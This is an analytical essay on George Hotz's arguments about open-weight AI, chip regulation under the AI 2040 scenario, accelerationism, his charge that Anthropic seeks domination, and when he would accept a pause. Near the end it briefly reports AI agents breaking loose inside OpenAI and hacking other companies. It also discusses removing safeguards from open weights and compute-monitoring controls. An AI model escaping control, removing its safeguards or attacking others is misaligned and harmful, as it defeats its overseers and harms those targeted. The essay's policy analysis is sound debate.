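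In the hotel example, the assistant's loyalty harms only a company that misses a commission. Other drivers and the murdered woman's family have far more at stake in Plan L, and they never agreed to it. The gun comparison also leaves out that an AI can help a criminal in ways a gun can't, such as by explaining how to dispose of the body. In 2023 Hotz told Fridman not to worry about people too stupid to find bomb-making instructions themselves, because they couldn't get the materials either. But the AI in Plan L gets the meth equipment delivered the same day, which removes the obstacle he was relying on.

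An AI can be loyal to its user within limits, as a lawyer is to a client. A lawyer must put the client's interests first and keep quiet about a past killing, but may not help hide the weapon or plan another killing. An AI with similar limits would find its user a cheaper room but refuse to help with a murder. Hotz objects that "some large tech company" would then dictate what he can do. That is a good reason for legislatures to set the limits, as they largely do for everyone else who might help with a crime. But with open weights, a determined owner can train the AI to stop refusing, wherever the limits are set.

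### The money behind the warnings

The day after Plan L, Hotz argued on the geohot blog that frontier labs warn against open models because they fear becoming interchangeable suppliers, and that their talk of safety and China is cover. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, many companies can sell access to it, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. AI still creates a great deal of value, but the labs don't capture it, as he had been predicting since February 2025. He wrote that this gives them a strong incentive to hide that AI comes mostly from better computers and not from the labs. In his view, fear also helps keep investors interested, which he summarised as "the doom justifies the valuation" in the URL of a June 2026 post.

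He had said similar things for years. In 2023 he told Fridman that OpenAI had used safety to hype GPT-2, an early language model that now looks laughable. Fridman suggested that the company might have been practicing careful release on a weak model, and Hotz called that a charitable interpretation.

The labs have not all behaved as his theory predicts. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander describes a 2026 open letter supporting open weights. OpenAI signed it, although it has about as much to lose from cheap competition as any company. Microsoft and Nvidia signed too, but they sell computing power and chips, and cheap models could bring them more customers. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, which may not mean much if, as Alexander reports, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking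 capabilities within a year. Signing a letter commits a company to very little, so the letter doesn't refute Hotz, but it suggests that commercial interest is a poor guide to who opposes open weights.

Neither Anthropic's valuation nor Hotz's sales of tinyboxes affects whether an open model can help someone make a pathogen, so their commercial interests do not settle the argument.

### How dangerous open models are

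Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously agree with Hotz about open weights. One is antirez, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database. He believes AI could cause human extinction, yet calls open models the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab, while employees are testing a new model. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. Developers usually release an open model after testing it and after the public has had paid access to similar models for some time. He also thinks developers could leave dangerous branches of biology out of the training data.

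But antirez concludes that there should be an international safety organization recognized by governments, an idea Hotz would hate. Antirez wants one because he does not think a company should decide by itself whether its model is safe.

Part of his case depends on open models staying behind closed ones. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the closed frontier and says the gap has held for several years. He thinks that if the labs can align their closed models, people would have six months to use them to prepare for dangerous open ones.

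The delay makes open models safer to release, but it is awkward for Hotz because it always leaves ordinary owners some months behind the organizations they are supposed to keep in check. Labs also withhold some of their strongest models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Hacking is the most immediate danger, since AI models can already do it well. But antirez argues that restricting the models could weaken the defense. Without access to strong models, open-source maintainers will miss security bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can get into closed models or retrain open ones for hacking. This supports Hotz's idea of using AI to defend against AI, though by this account attackers can use open models too.

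The Astral Codex Ten post predicts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models, after which governments will panic and ban them. Alexander would not campaign for a ban beforehand. He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons, noting that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he thinks one small attack would be enough to provoke a ban. He admits that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that the small one might never come. A ban would also come too late to recall models people had already downloaded.

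### Would AI 2040 take his GPUs?

Hotz wrote Plan L in answer to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published that July. *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hotz called the plan's international consortium "just world government with sci-fi characteristics" and predicted that it would take people's graphics cards the way Franklin Roosevelt took their gold. Roosevelt's 1933 order made Americans sell most of their gold to the government at a fixed price, though each person could keep $100 worth of coins.

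Alexander, who helped write the same group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, lists the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. AI chip factories, companies that buy the chips and data centers that house them would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell their chips. Data centers that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually the chips would contain software that let either the United States or China halt them.

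"World government" is an exaggeration. Under the plan, each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. But Washington or Beijing could switch off the chips of a company in a third country, so the distinction might not reassure that company much. A critic in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also complains that the plan describes in detail how to make chips visible to governments but has no real procedure for making decisions.

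Under the plan, nobody would confiscate existing laptops or phones. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander reassures readers that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs $40,000, so a cheaper computer can't contain one. That test doesn't work for second-hand chips. The $60,000 tinybox that sold out in November contains four refurbished MI300X chips, AMD's competitor to the H100, so the whole machine costs $15,000 per chip. Its buyers are individuals and small companies who keep data-center chips under a desk. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten also said that the worry was home servers, not laptops. Hotz's fear of confiscation is reasonable for machines like these, though the plan could exempt them and lose little,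 since about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers.

Plan A would affect Hotz more through its ban on training new open-weight models after 2030, though people could keep the ones they already had. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that anyone with enough chips could build something comparable. One of the plan's defenders wrote in the comments on the critic's post that the plan would still work without the ban, so Hotz's biggest loss may not be necessary.

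Plan A also resembles the cap he proposed to Leahy. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies will each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. If that means the leader and nine others, the leader would have at most 31% of the group's total, well below 51%. The register of chips would provide the count that his cap requires. Astral Codex Ten raises a better objection for him than the one about gold, which is that a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open weights and leave out the parts that spread power. Hotz has the same fear about a pause.

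### The laws that already exist

The AI safety laws enacted so far in the United States regulate the companies Hotz distrusts and place no requirements on someone with a tinybox. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. California has had a similar law since January 2026. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

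Federal chip rules go further. Alexander writes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify who their customers and their customers' customers are, and to have an outside laboratory check the chips' performance. The rules were part of a scheme for selling certain chips to China, and Alexander had not heard any of Plan A's opponents object to them.

The greatest threat to open weights may come from government decisions that no legislature has voted on. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared that hackers and terrorists would use it, and allowed it back only after the company promised more safeguards. The developer of an open model can't make that promise, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

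## How far he supports acceleration, and when he would accept a pause

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began online in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Its name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), which tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Hotz has a lot in common with the accelerationists and is openly rude about effective altruists. But in November 2026 he wrote that he would support a pause in AI under one condition, which is hard to reconcile with wanting AI as fast as possible.

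### What he shares with the accelerationists

Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer, promotes e/acc under the pseudonym Based Beff Jezos. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, the introduction to an interview with him, quotes his claim to be building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". The phrase refers to the idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organize itself into structures that capture and use more of it. On this view, life and civilization are such structures, and Verdon expects AI to continue the process.

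Even if the physics is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should help. People build dams even though water tends to run downhill. Hotz drew the same distinction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, when he said that we could learn nothing about how a civilization ought to respond from a machine's ability to imitate a girlfriend perfectly.

Verdon's practical aim is closer to Hotz's. According to Reason, Verdon wants artificial general intelligence to arrive quickly and stay beyond the control of any single company or government. The interview also covers a "Second Amendment for AI", an idea similar to Hotz's comparison of AI to guns. Both men also have a business interest in AI hardware. Verdon's company, Extropic, raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for running AI models.

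Hotz told Fridman that his central thesis about the world was that centralizing power is bad and decentralizing it is good. He gave this as a reason for starting tiny corp. He likes Nvidia, but if its chips became ten times better than everyone else's, whoever could secure them would have a big advantage. He thought a government might nationalize the company to get them.

He also enjoys the technology as much as any accelerationist. In *I love LLMs, I hate hype*, from July 2026, he described setting up a Linux computer with a coding agent that ran on a local model. He told it to install a program with his usual settings, it did so, and he declared that the Year of the Linux Desktop had finally arrived. (Linux users have been predicting that year for decades.)

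Many accelerationists are relaxed about machines eventually succeeding people, and so is Hotz. In 2023 he called silicon "another stack for life", meaning a set of layers built on one another, which for living things begin with molecules that copy themselves. He had once posted pictures of Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden next to computers from 1980 and 2020 to show that humans hadn't changed between those years. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* he added that machines are much better suited to space than we are. These are long-term forecasts, though, and he doesn't say that anyone should try to make them come true sooner.

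### Where he parts from them

Hotz's blog posts of 12 July, 17 November and 30 November 2026 discuss how fast AI is moving and who will control it, but none of them mentions e/acc. They show that he shares some of the movement's tastes, but that doesn't make him a member.

He dislikes the urgency that often comes with enthusiasm for AI. In the July post he complained about "constant bullshit about some window closing" and about people who warn that anyone outside San Francisco will fall hopelessly behind. He also thought AI progress was coming mostly from better computers. If so, a movement that campaigns for acceleration can't speed it up much.

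He also trusts business less than accelerationists usually do. He told Fridman that he had found 95% of people in the hacking world good and 5% bad, but that when he founded comma.ai he saw the reverse in business, which he called "a world that promotes psychopathy". He admitted that this might be his own bias, since hackers tend to share his values. He complained that free markets had filled television with reality shows because those hold people's attention, and said that cryptocurrency would have been beautiful without the money.

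Hotz also does not want people to give up control for its own sake. He and Fridman were discussing difficulties that someone can turn off with a knob, unlike those of surviving in the woods. When Fridman asked what would happen if people had no access to the knob, Hotz said that was perhaps even scarier, and that it would be horrifying for humans to build something and then "throw the knob away in some grand romantic gesture". Later in the interview he said he hoped "they" would lose control, but he meant the people who want to keep AI in a few trusted hands.

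According to Reason, Verdon, like Hotz, opposes a single winner. But Verdon wants both speed and dispersed power, while Hotz would give up speed if he could be sure that power would stay dispersed.

### The accusation against Anthropic

On 17 November 2026 Hotz published *My Empire of Dirt*, a short and very angry post. In it he accuses Anthropic of pursuing recursive self-improvement to dominate everyone else, and blames "EA, or whatever that cult calls themselves". He writes that he grew up on the same online essays as these people and is surprised that they, of all people, would do what makes AI turn out badly.

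He had predicted it in June 2023, when he told Fridman that AI safety people were "going to build the exact thing they fear", because they wanted one model that they controlled and aligned. He thought this was the only way to end up "paperclipped", a reference to the thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal turns the world into paperclips. His surprise in 2026 may be genuine, but it isn't a good guide to what he used to think.

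Hotz thinks the strategy would fail even for those who pursue it, because a self-improving economy of machines would need neither Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor the special shares that let a few people control the company. He calls the US government the biggest sucker of all.

The evidence for these two claims is very different. The first is that Anthropic is getting close to recursive self-improvement, and the company has said something similar. In *AI #193*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Anthropic's amended securities filing, in which it warned investors that "we may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. On 10 November, a week before Hotz's post, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

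Hotz's second claim is that Anthropic wants to rule. He offers no document, leak or witness to support it. He links to two of his own posts from earlier that month and to the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*.

Anthropic says its mission is to help the world make a safe transition through transformative AI, and it has long argued that it needs to build the most capable models to study their dangers. Amodei has also argued publicly for controlling the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* lists five things AI legislation should include and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. A company could say all this and still end up with enormous power, but Hotz's dislike of Anthropic's founders isn't enough to show that power was their goal.

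Some of Anthropic's staff give a less sinister but still alarming explanation. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Gilman (2026) recounts in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that two colleagues, speaking only for themselves, backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks said that competitive pressure keeps people building anyway. If they are right, Anthropic could bring about the result Hotz fears without anyone there wanting to dominate the world.

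Scott Alexander, who is outside the company, has defended the closest plan to the strategy Hotz describes. He calls it Plan C, and Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, companies that care about alignment race ahead and widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and work on making one system safe. They then release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

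Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same thing as a nationalist race to beat foreigners, since both rest on the belief that we are the good guys. Borrowing a test from Alexander's own older writing, he judges a method by whether it works better for good people than for bad ones. Honest debate passes, at least in ideal conditions, because true claims have better evidence. Violence fails, and so does a race for the strongest AI, since a lead is just as useful to someone with bad intentions. This criticism is much stronger than Hotz's because it applies even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere.

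Hotz's talk of a cult also hides how much people who worry about AI disagree with one another. The "SURA" in Buterin's title stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". On this view, people should leave their company if they think it is building something that could end the world, and say so publicly. Alexander opposes putting that first. Mowshowitz, who worries about the same dangers, wrote a long reply telling people to stop building.

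### His prediction of a world war

In *My Empire of Dirt*, Hotz predicts that the attempt at domination would lead to World War III, though he doesn't think it would end humanity. He expects war because "the takeoff will not be fast enough to stop that" and other countries won't submit. A slow takeoff gives rivals time to see what is coming and attack before it is over.

This is the logic of preventive war. Suppose a government thinks it has a 40% chance of winning a war today but would have only a 5% chance in two years, once its rival's AI had pulled ahead. If it also believes the rival intends to dominate it, it has a reason to fight now. Slow progress, which Hotz found reassuring in 2023, makes such a war possible.

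But governments have lived through a similar situation without fighting. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could expect the American stockpile to grow, yet neither attacked the other. Their leaders had just come through a terrible war, however, and Soviet scientists were working on their own bomb. A government that saw no hope of catching up might behave differently. Still, the example shows that fear of a rival's lead doesn't make war inevitable, while Hotz writes as if the outcome were already decided.

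He adds that China and its allies would "undoubtedly" win a war lasting more than a year, because they can gather more resources and produce more. To support this, he asks whether the reader has ever played a real-time strategy game. Industrial capacity matters in long wars, but both countries have nuclear weapons, and he doesn't explain how the war would last a year without either side using them.

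He even calls the war "the good outcome". The alternative he has in mind is a machine with the novel's magical power over matter. He is 99% sure such a machine can't exist, but he would find it far more horrifying than war. Thirteen days later, in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, he was less certain about everything. He expected "a wild ride" and wrote that he couldn't say what would happen.

### The pause he would accept

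The same post contains the statement that moves him furthest from accelerationism: "If we could somehow magically pause AI, I'd be onboard". He then says that he fears the practical realities of a pause would lead to centralization of power, and that he would rather take his chances with "Nature" than with "Psychopaths". Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A pause that gave nobody extra power would be worth having.
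2. A real pause needs someone to enforce it.
3. Whoever enforces it gains power over everyone else.
4. Concentrated power of that kind is worse than the dangers of AI without a pause.
5. So a real pause would be worse than none.

His offer to accept a pause depends on magic, so it doesn't commit him to much, though he would still be giving something up. He runs Kimi K3.1 on his own machines and expects to have a local model "clearly smarter than me in a year or two", and he thanks the labs that publish their weights for making this possible. A pause now would probably deprive him of that model.

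Hotz has long believed the fourth step. In 2023 he said he would "always take anarchy over tyranny", because with anarchy you have a chance. The argument depends mostly on the third step, and supporters of an international pause have a good reply to it, which is that countries can check one another without handing power to a common ruler. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government could catch the other cheating without having the power to give it orders.

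A verified pause could work similarly. The United States and China would each stop their companies from training stronger models and let the other inspect their largest data centers. If one side broke the agreement, the other could resume training. The strongest organizations would give up the most. This is close to the position that nobody should have such machines, which Hotz told Fridman he could respect.

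A pause could also begin without an enforcer. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one frontier lab stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. The lab would define the pause to suit its own teams, and move people to alignment and products instead of firing them. If other labs didn't follow, it would resume training. This gives nobody power over anyone else, so the second step of Hotz's argument fails as long as the pause remains voluntary.

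One weakness of a conditional pause is that a lab may be unable to stop itself. In 2023 Hotz told Fridman that Google's chief executive couldn't shut down google.com, because the board would remove him as soon as revenue fell to zero. He thought the same would be true of AI, but made an exception for Mark Zuckerberg, who he believed could turn off Facebook. The special shares he mocks at Anthropic might give its leaders similar freedom. Irving adds that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, which they tend not to do.

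Hotz's fear becomes more plausible the longer a pause lasts. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. In 2023 he described the first tinybox as having almost a petaflop of computing power, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a run of that size would take it more than 3,000 years, and inspectors could safely ignore such a machine. But if better methods cut the necessary calculations tenfold every year, after four years the same result would need only 10²² calculations, and the machine could in principle finish in about four months. Inspectors would then have to watch computers under people's desks or stop the research that improves the methods, which might mean watching researchers. His remark about the "powder keg" of inefficient software suggests that large improvements remain to be found.

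A pause would also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. If it banned training but not use, a lab with a strong unreleased model could keep using it while competitors were barred from training their own. A treaty could also restrict the use of such models, though that would need more inspection. These are good reasons to keep any pause short, set an end date and exempt no governments, but they don't show that every pause leads to tyranny.

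The choice between nature and psychopaths is the weakest part of the passage, because Hotz would face the psychopaths with or without a pause. Without one, the executives he had accused two weeks earlier of trying to dominate the world would control the strongest AI.

The machines also don't behave much like nature. In 2023 Hotz dismissed an AI that spreads by itself as B-movie material, and said that if a model writes viruses, "it's because the human told it to". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a review of the past year, describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July.

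Hotz ends the passage by wishing for "better institutions staffed by people like this", with a link to Buterin's essay. The choice is surprising because in July Hotz had dismissed an international AI body as world government. Like Hotz, Buterin wants open models and defenses spread among many people. But according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he also wants cryptographic checks and international oversight.
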